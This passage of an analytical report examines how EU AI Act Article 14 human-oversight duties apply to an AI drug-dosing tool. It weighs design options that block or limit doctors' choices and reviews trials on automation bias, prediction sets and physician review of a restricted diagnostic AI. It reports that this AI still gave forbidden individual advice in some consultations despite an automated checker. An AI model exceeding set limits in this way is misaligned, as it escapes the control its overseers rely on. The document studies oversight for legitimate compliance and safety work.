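| C, three doses plus "other dose" | Supports oversight | Text | Could set how full a reason the doctor must give |
| D, kidney result before acceptance | Supports oversight, modestly | Inference | Could limit the step to patients for whom it matters |
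| E, no advice outside the intended purpose | Neutral; supports oversight if the tool explains why it has stopped | Recital 73 and inference | Little, since the doctor can still prescribe |
| No reject or stop control | Conflicts | Text | Could change the form of the control, but rarely its existence |

The two versions of **Design A** need separate verdicts because they restrict different parties. A cap on the model's suggestions keeps the AI within limits people have set, as Recital 73 envisages. The tool should still show or log each suggestion the cap changes, so that the cap doesn't hide a fault in the model. A cap on every order is a safety measure under Article 9, and the company should describe it as one.

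Proportionality matters most for that second kind of cap. The company could reasonably argue that a slow route for exceptions is good enough at 200 mg, where exceptions are rare, but not at 30 mg on a cancer ward, where doctors would need it every day.

**Design B** has an accept button, and the company might say that no dose goes out without a doctor's approval. Baum and Laux point out that having to approve every output does not make someone an overseer if they approve without real judgement. With this design, even a doctor who judges carefully may have no way to order the right dose through the tool.

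The company might argue that Design B is proportionate for inexperienced doctors and cite AESIA's guide, which advises that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance around the system must be. That advice describes what a weakly overseen system needs. It does not allow a company to trade oversight for more testing, because a guide cannot waive an ability that the Act lists. Requiring a second signature for doses outside the shortlist would protect patients from inexperienced doctors' mistakes and keep the override in place, provided that someone is on duty to sign.

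**Design C** supports oversight because its "other dose" field provides the override described in point (d). The shortlist does not contribute to oversight, and the company should not claim that it does. Proportionality gives the company some freedom to decide how much explanation the doctor must enter. A few words should be enough for a dose slightly lower than the model's, while a dose ten times higher could fairly require more.

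**Design D** disables the accept button until the doctor opens the kidney result. Although this removes an option, it comes closest to the two-person rule in paragraph 5 because it keeps the doctor from accepting the AI's output too early. Showing the doctor the kidney result helps with point (a), and interrupting automatic acceptance helps with point (b). The help is modest, because a doctor can open the result without reading it. This assessment would change if the company also disabled the reject button or the dose field, because a broken laboratory link could then stop the doctor from rejecting the output or changing the dose.

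**Design E** takes nothing from the doctor that Article 14 protects. Point (d) covers the power to refuse the AI's advice and does not create a right to receive it. Under Recital 73, people should also be able to ensure that systems are used as intended, and a tool that does not run for children helps them do so. The EDPS recommends guardrails of this kind, which halt a system in conditions it cannot handle, but adds that the system should make this clear to users. If the dosing screen went blank, a doctor might think the software had crashed and try again with a different age.

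The company also has to make its documents match the switch. The European Commission expects providers to describe any limits on use clearly and consistently in all their materials, so a tool that does not run for children should not appear in a brochure about children's wards.

**Removing the reject and stop controls** conflicts with the wording of points (d) and (e). If the tool sends its dose to the pharmacy after ten seconds, a reject button lets the doctor block it within that time. Without the button, the doctor can only watch, and Sterz and colleagues do not accept an observer as an effective overseer.

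A company worried about accidental stops could take less drastic measures, such as requiring the nurse to hold the button for two seconds, or asking for confirmation while the pump keeps running at the last rate a person approved. Proportionality allows these changes to the form of the stop control, but the control must still be usable under pressure. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with too little information and training hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

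The proportionality wording allows the most leeway where nobody could react in time. An implanted device that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds cannot wait for a doctor's veto. If such a device used a high-risk AI system, its maker could argue that it is enough for doctors to set the thresholds beforehand, review each shock afterwards and switch the function off between episodes. This is an inference from "as appropriate and proportionate", but a fairly strong one, because a stop button offers no protection if no one can reach it in time. The argument would not help the dosing company, whose tool can easily wait for the doctor.

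## How well clinicians catch AI errors when every option is open

The company can argue that blocking a wrong dose could protect more patients than an override doctors don't use, because doctors who are free to reject the dose may accept it anyway. Experiments partly support this. Clinicians who could reject AI advice still followed some of it when it was wrong, even after training and warnings. But estimates of how often this happens differ widely, and one of the most striking is easy to misread.

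### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Bauer cites a finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI, and treats it as a failure of Article 14(4)(b) that the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent". The finding comes from *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 scans. Each clinician read every scan once with the AI's diagnosis on screen and once without it, in random order, with a two-week break in between.

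The errors in this study were the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The team identified them from what surgeons later found or, for patients who had no operation, from the judgement of three specialists.

With AI, clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their wrong readings fell from roughly 1,020 to 290 out of 8,000. In 132 of those 290 readings, or 45.5%, the clinician had been right alone but gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. This percentage is a share of the remaining errors, so it would rise if the AI corrected more of the clinicians' other mistakes, even if it misled them no more often.

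A better measure of oversight is what clinicians did when the AI was wrong. Based on the published proportions, they switched to a wrong answer in about a quarter of the cases they had gotten right alone. This may overstate the AI's influence, because people who read a hard scan twice don't always agree with themselves. In 0.8% of all readings, clinicians corrected a wrong answer even though the AI was also wrong.

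Other results from the study better support Bauer. Wang and colleagues had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. The screen displayed that confidence and colour-coded it. Yet the AI misled clinicians most often when its confidence was only 25%, and in those cases they did worse with it than without it. Point (b) is about staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but all 20 clinicians the team interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

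Experience gave clinicians only partial protection against the AI's errors. The AI misled the nine specialists an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times each for the 15 clinicians without sports medicine training. It also corrected far more errors by clinicians without that training (36 each, compared with four for each specialist). A hospital that gives the dosing tool to junior doctors because they need it most may therefore be choosing the people least able to oversee it.

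### Planted errors in language models' advice

Advice from a language model can be harder to check than a yes or no about a ligament. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group was offered error-free suggestions, and for the other, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. The group offered the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the group average.

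All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this research, points out that the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the course helped. But the course did not prevent the problem, so a hospital that hopes to meet Article 26 mainly through training has reason for concern.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested an interface change that removed no options. They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each suggestion, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points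 higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging for a provider that wants to leave every option open. But the traffic light may work less well on errors that the AI makes itself. Several models can make the same genuine mistake, in which case the light would be green, but they are unlikely to share a mistake that a researcher has inserted by hand.

Explaining the advice may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

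Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and mixed. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached patients' final records. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. These physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. This doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes, since similar notes could also mean that they paid it little attention.

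### Errors in reading images

Two recent pathology experiments, in which experts examined tissue with AI help, produced very different figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such changes more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

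*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with a more accurate model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those 120 (a tenth), pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. The proportion in the knee study was just under a fifth.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect than either of these results. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use do.

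Clinicians may find AI errors hardest to catch when the screen shows nothing they could question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening. The finding still matters for the dosing tool, because doctors also see nothing to question when the interface hides a dose without telling them.

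### Where clinicians and AI do well together

The best contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious findings. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, earlier results showed that AI support increased cancer detection by 29% and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

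The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the team had set. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

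*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* stresses that MASAI is one trial in one country with one AI system. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. It tested the screening process as a whole, which can produce good results because the AI is usually right, even if radiologists are mediocre at noticing when it is wrong.

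Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can check with little effort, such as a marked area on a mammogram. Checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. This hypothesis fits the trials fairly well. A suggested dose falls in between. A doctor can compare it with a kidney result in seconds if the screen shows the result, but cannot easily judge how the model weighted a dozen other facts about the patient.

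Overseers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

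The trade magazine Medical Economics attributes part of this pattern to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It says the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The company could cite this in favour of a shortlist, which would stop doctors from rejecting a good dose on the list for a bad one off it. But the shortlist would also stop doctors from choosing a better dose when the list was wrong.

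### What scholars conclude, and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that most research finds people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He argues that requiring oversight therefore makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies pass the blame to front-line staff. With the dosing tool, the company could sell a model it knows to be unreliable, point to the override button, and leave the doctor to answer for an overdose.

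One reply is that the Act requires the AI system itself to be sound, in addition to requiring oversight, so adding an override button does not excuse a bad model. Another is that Green studied government decisions, such as bail and welfare, and the MASAI trial shows that a medical process involving people can work well.

Neither reply fully answers the criticism. Green would keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The demand for evidence is the most useful part for Article 14. It applies to option removal too, because a company could hide a model's worst outputs and present the filter as proof that the model is safe.

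Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty on automation bias. The duty concerns awareness, which is a state of mind. Courts do infer states of mind, such as criminal intent, but here they would usually need signs that the bias had occurred, which requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. In a hiring example, three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, yet people may still disagree about whether the process was unfair.

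Medicine can often answer this objection better, since surgery can eventually show whether a ligament was torn. The objection is stronger for dosing, where two good doctors may choose different amounts, but a dose that stopped the patient's breathing would be hard to defend. Enforcement is therefore likely to be easier for gross errors than for small ones, and gross errors are also the ones a company can most easily block.

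Blocking lethal doses would not satisfy point (b), which concerns awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for requiring only awareness, because some measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. They would read the article as requiring effective measures that make the bias less likely. Blocking a lethal dose neither makes doctors more aware of the bias nor makes it less likely. It only limits the damage when they rely on the tool too much.

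Providers looking for measures against automation bias may find little they can use in current research. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked.

### What this means for removing options

A block works whether or not the doctor is paying attention, so the company's argument is sound for errors it already knows about. Suppose the tool suggests a wrong dose for 100 patients in a year. Sixty of these are overdoses for people with kidney failure, and the company can block them. The other 40 come from faults nobody has found, such as a mix-up of two patients' weights, and the doses look ordinary. If doctors accept a quarter of the wrong suggestions they see, 25 patients get a wrong dose without the block and 10 get one with it.

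Fifteen fewer patients is a real gain, but the doctors still accept one in four of the errors that reach them. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because doctors would probably notice more of the gross overdoses themselves and fewer of the ordinary-looking errors.

Removing the obvious mistakes could make the rest harder to catch. Bauer argues that people become less able to oversee a system when it works well, and some early evidence suggests that clinicians lose skill. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

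A single doctor cannot detect some errors. Sánchez also describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have known this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A filter would not have helped either, because the company could not have written a rule to block the failure without first knowing about it.

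When a doctor catches an error, rejecting the output may not correct the system. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors that AI systems made while working step by step through patient cases, many of them records of real hospital admissions. A bare rejection, which only told the system to reconsider, fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. However, new potentially unsafe advice followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections, so the doctor has to keep checking the output after correcting an error. A filter that deletes a dose is closer to a bare rejection, and if it does so without telling the doctor, the doctor can't explain what was wrong.

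The company could instead withhold the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead, without restricting the doctor's choices. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77 and lost only 27 of 833 corrections. They ran no new experiment and chose the risky range from the same readings they tested it on, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Total errors would have fallen only from 290 to 265. In a separate simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding advice helped when the human was the better judge and hurt when the model was. The company would therefore need to know, for each group of patients, whether its tool or the doctor is better at choosing doses.

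## What happens when an interface restricts choices

Blocking a drug order changes what clinicians prescribe, but it can also keep patients from getting a drug they need. A hospital trial in Philadelphia found both effects within about six months of testing a fixed rule about two drugs. The main experiments in which an AI model chooses the options have used online volunteers who sorted pictures or played a game.

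### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. In August 2006, a team led by the epidemiologist Brian Strom began a trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres. The team randomly assigned some of them to a new alert and left the others with the existing safeguard. According to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, that safeguard relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

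The new alert, a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. A determined clinician could still order them, so the software did not completely remove the option.

The team counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the group with the block and after 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more.

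The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial early because of the delays. The board had initially rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that leaving any patients with the old safeguard would be unethical.

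Stopping an order helps only if the patient is better off without the drug combination. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Some of the 85 stopped orders may therefore have been correct, and stopping those would not be a benefit to weigh against the four delays.

The delays also show that a way around a block may not be enough. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts, so the block evidently didn't stop many of them, but four patients still waited too long. If the dosing company relies on an exception procedure for unusual patients, it needs to measure how quickly those patients get their dose.

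### What warnings achieve

Hospitals are tempted to use blocks because clinicians dismiss so many warnings. Many dismissals are probably sensible, because an alert can be irrelevant to the patient. But in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn that when there are too many alerts, doctors override important ones as well.

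Warnings can work even when doctors override most of them. Doctors who dismiss 90 of 100 warnings may still act on the ten that matter. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is a systematic review of 69 studies. Almost all of them reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit.

The review found particularly convincing benefits for patients in its one study of dosing in kidney disease. It suggests that clinicians may already recognise how important it is to adjust these doses. This weakens the dosing company's case for hiding a dose that is dangerous for these patients, because a warning might protect many of them and still leave the dose available. But this is only one study, and warnings can also do harm. In another study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic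 treatment around heart surgery.

Changing a menu is closer to what the company did. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a scoping review of attempts to reduce unnecessary care, includes 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, the ready-made menus from which doctors order tests and drugs. Five of the 13 had favourable results, compared with 12 of 28 studies of alerts. On this evidence, changing the menu is no more reliable than showing an alert. But the changes studied were meant to reduce unnecessary tests and antibiotics, so the results may not apply to lethal doses.

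Studies of hard stops are hard to compare because researchers use the term differently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, uses it for alerts that can let the user continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses it for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, so a question with a "yes" button would count.

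Hospitals in the North Carolina study built the same rule into their software in different ways. Some prescribers saw a link to the law or a question about whether they were complying with it. Elsewhere, the software filled in a supply of three, five or seven days. One administrator said that because of the alerts, prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that". Only this last version removes an option, so a company that cites research on hard stops should check what the software in each study did.

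### How a model draws up a list

A pharmacist's limit is the same for every patient it covers, but a model can produce a new list of options for each case. Researchers call this list a prediction set if it contains the answers that the model scores as plausible for that case. Designers often build prediction sets with conformal prediction, which lets them choose how often the set should contain the right answer.

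Suppose the designers want the list to include the right answer 95% of the time and have 99 past cases with known right answers. They score each case as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means that the model gave that answer a low probability. They sort the 99 scores from low to high and use the 95th as the cut-off. For a new patient, the software scores every possible answer in the same way and lists those at or below the cut-off.

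If the new patient comes from the same population as the past cases, the score of their right answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. It falls in the first 95 places, and so gets onto the list, 95% of the time. In symbols, the guarantee is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is what the model knows about the patient, C(X) is the list, Y is the right answer and α is the proportion of misses the designers accept, in this case 5%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of past cases. With 99 cases, the list contains the right answer between 95% and 96% of the time. The designers could ask for 99% instead, but the lists would get longer and rule out fewer doses.

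### Volunteers who could not leave the list

People may do better when the software requires them to choose from such a list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 judgements about what was in 1,200 distorted photographs. The 16 possible answers included bear, bottle and truck. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them give an answer not on it.

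People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model used to produce the lists of options. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could choose outside it, across the whole range of settings that gave competitive results.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found a right answer that was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This explanation is incomplete because some of those wrong answers may have been chosen from the list, which the strict version does not prevent. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence.

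This result favours a dosing tool that accepts only three listed doses over one that adds an "other dose" field. But the participants, whom the paper calls "experts", were online volunteers sorting photographs. They also saw the same pictures as the model, whereas a doctor can learn things from a patient that the model doesn't know.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a series of connected decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 online participants each played ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI trained on the game ranked the burning squares, and the software faded out those the player could not choose. The researchers varied the restriction from almost no choice to a free choice of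 any burning square.

At the best setting, players scored 29.65% higher than players with a free choice and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the AI, which was much better at the game than they were. The 2.31% gain may be slightly overstated because it comes from the best of several dozen settings. It also comes from what Straitouri and colleagues call a toy game.

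The comparison groups matter more for the dosing tool. No group could see which squares the AI preferred and still choose others. Restricted players did better than unaided ones, but the experiment did not test whether restricting people works better than advising them.

Neither experiment tested clinicians, but *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a study of a Google tool that supports skin diagnosis with prediction sets. Doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. The paper does not report that the tool required users to choose a diagnosis from its list.

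### Better on average, worse for some patients

Suppose the dosing tool offers three doses of morphine and accepts no others, and each of 1,000 patients has exactly one right dose. The figures below are invented.

| | Patients | Doctor right without the tool | Doctor right with the three-dose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose is on the list | 950 | 770 | 855 |
| Right dose is missing | 50 | 30 | 0 |
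| All patients | 1,000 | 800 | 855 |

When the right dose is on the list, doctors choose it 90% of the time, so the tool produces 55 more correct orders per 1,000 than doctors alone. A strict list improves average accuracy if the proportion of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by how often people then choose it, is greater than their accuracy without the list. Here, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is more than 0.80. If only 88% of the lists contained the right dose, the result would be 0.792, and the tool would make prescribing less accurate.

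The tool does not offer the correct dose for 50 of the patients, so no doctor, however good, can select it there. Without the tool, doctors would have chosen correctly for 30 of these patients. One of them might be the cancer patient whose doctor knows that 60 mg is the right dose.

If the software had an "other dose" field, doctors might use it to prescribe correctly for 20 of those 30 patients, but also use it 40 times to replace a right dose on the list with a wrong one. The total would fall from 855 correct orders to 835. The company could truthfully say that the strict list is more accurate, even though, as the hospital could point out, it forces wrong doses on patients whose doctors knew better. Accuracy figures cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether an error the software imposes is worse than one a doctor makes freely.

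The list that gives the highest average accuracy can even leave out the most likely answer. De Toni and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, which we can think of as diseases A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Doctors can only guess when the patient has A. When the patient has B or C, they sometimes mistake it for A but never confuse B with C. With all three diseases on the list, they are right 49% of the time. If the software hides A, they are right 60% of the time, because they always recognise B and C, but every patient with A, the most common disease, is misdiagnosed.

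Straitouri and colleagues call the loss to the 30 morphine patients "counterfactual harm", meaning that someone would have decided correctly alone but decides wrongly with the tool. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the tool, so the researchers assume that shortening the list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on it. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the right answer is missing from the list, which gives 30 patients, or 3%.

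That assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that people do at least as well, on average, with a shorter list that still contains the right answer. Under this weaker assumption, records of how doctors prescribe without the tool imply harm to between 30 and 210 patients. The upper figure adds the 180 patients whose right dose is on the list but whose doctors would have been wrong alone. A trial of the tool would narrow the range. In the example, doctors with the tool choose wrongly 95 times when the right dose is on the list, so the harm cannot exceed 125 patients.

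Designers can also use this measure to limit harm. Suppose the company accepts harm to no more than 1% of patients and has 500 records of doctors prescribing without the tool. Under the stronger assumption, the method of Straitouri and colleagues allows at most four records in which the doctor chose the right dose but the list would have left it out. If the company finds more, it has to make the lists longer.

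Tests of the method used data from picture-sorting experiments, including the one with 2,751 volunteers. Every restriction tested caused some harm, and the lists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. Designers would have had to give up some accuracy to stay within that limit.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that matter for morphine. The measure treats all errors as equally harmful, although one wrong dose might cause an hour of pain and another might stop the patient's breathing. And because the limit applies to average harm, one group of patients could suffer much more than another.

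### What the guarantee leaves out

The coverage guarantee has a similar problem with averages. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guarantee describes many patients over the long run, and that people sometimes mistake it for a statement about the patient in front of them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 morphine patients have healthy kidneys, and the list contains the right dose for 873 of them (97%). The other 100 have kidney failure, and the list contains the right dose for only 77. The total is still 950, so the tool reaches its 95% target even though it omits the right dose for nearly a quarter of the patients most at risk. Designers can aim for a separate guarantee for each group, but this takes more data.

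The guarantee also depends on how closely the past cases resemble the patients the tool will be used for. If the company set its cut-off using records from surgical wards, the 95% might not hold on a cancer ward.

Another objection is that a prediction set does not rank its members. A doctor who sees 2.5, 5 and 7.5 mg cannot tell whether the model assigned one dose a much higher probability than the others or gave all three the same probability. That matters because the most probable answer isn't always the safest choice. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sensibly follows up a possible melanoma even though psoriasis is more likely, because missing the cancer would be much worse.

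Their most serious objection is that a strict list does the most damage when a doctor is most useful, which is when the doctor has information the model lacks. Suppose a patient says she has been taking morphine tablets from an old prescription that isn't in her record. The model lists only low doses, suitable for someone new to the drug. The doctor knows these are too low but cannot order a higher one.

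If doctors never had such extra information, a strict list would be easier to defend, but it would be less clear why the doctor was choosing at all. Hullman and colleagues argue that automation should then give the best decisions, although a healthcare organisation might still want a doctor involved for liability reasons. The picture-sorting experiment was close to this situation because the volunteers had no information that the model lacked, so it provides little evidence about a doctor who has just talked to the patient.

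These objections apply mainly to forcing people to choose from the list. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to check for conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide which patients should stay in hospital. A long list can also show a doctor that the model is uncertain. The software can support these uses without blocking any other choice.

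### Restricting the AI instead of the doctor

A company can also restrict what the AI may do and leave the doctor's choices open. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. The system may ask about symptoms and medical history but may not give a patient an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and can revise the reply up to three times.

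After the interview, the system drafts a medical note and a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor sees both drafts beside the full transcript and can edit the drafts. The doctor then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, so the patient receives the message only after a doctor approves it.

The researchers tested the system in 60 scenarios with patient actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times: once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. More experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing their source, and independent doctors rated the results.

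Raters judged that g-AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the early-career doctors in 71.7%. The AI's questions covered 64.2% of the important warning symptoms, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Under automated marking, its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors.

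At 90.0%, six of the 60 consultations still contained advice. Telling an AI not to do something and having another AI check its replies is therefore weaker than withholding its message until a doctor approves it. For the dosing tool, the equivalent would be software that cannot send the model's dose to the pharmacy until a doctor approves it, but accepts any other dose the doctor enters.

The doctors who reviewed the drafts could correct them but did not always do so well. They accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent raters judged the reviewing doctor's decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases, and their usual complaint was poor editing. The edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%). Some drafts already had the correct diagnosis, which explains some of the edits that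 didn't help but not the ones that did harm.

Reviewing the AI's work took about 60% of the time that primary care doctors spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. That is a useful saving if the review is good enough. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their study does not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because the human groups worked in an unfamiliar way.

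The study also doesn't establish how often a reviewing doctor would stop a dangerous plan. The doctors reviewed whatever drafts the AI and the human interviewers produced, and most of the AI's diagnoses were right. If the dosing company copied the approval step, it would still have to show doctors some dangerous doses in a simulation and count how many they approved.

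## How a provider would show compliance

A notified body has to assess the dosing tool before the company can sell it, and may well ask how many dangerous doses doctors approved in testing. No harmonised standard yet specifies how much evidence is enough, but a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, gives some idea of the questions the company will have to answer.

### The draft standard on human oversight

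CEN and CENELEC first planned a single standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described it that way in February. They have since split it into three parts, with prEN 18229-3 covering oversight. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. As of early December, no outcome appears to be public.

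The August text could become the standard more or less as it stands if CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure for AI standards that lets them do this if the comment stage ends in approval, and deal with the comments in the next version. The standard would still create no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cited it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had come out by 21 October 2026.

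DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft and provides only the table of contents for free. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that access to work on EU AI standards is a wider concern.

The table of contents listed by DIN does show how the drafters have divided up Article 14, with separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. This fits the view that each of these needs something different from the interface, but it doesn't show whether every system must offer all four. European standards mix requirements with recommendations, and a heading doesn't show which a clause contains.

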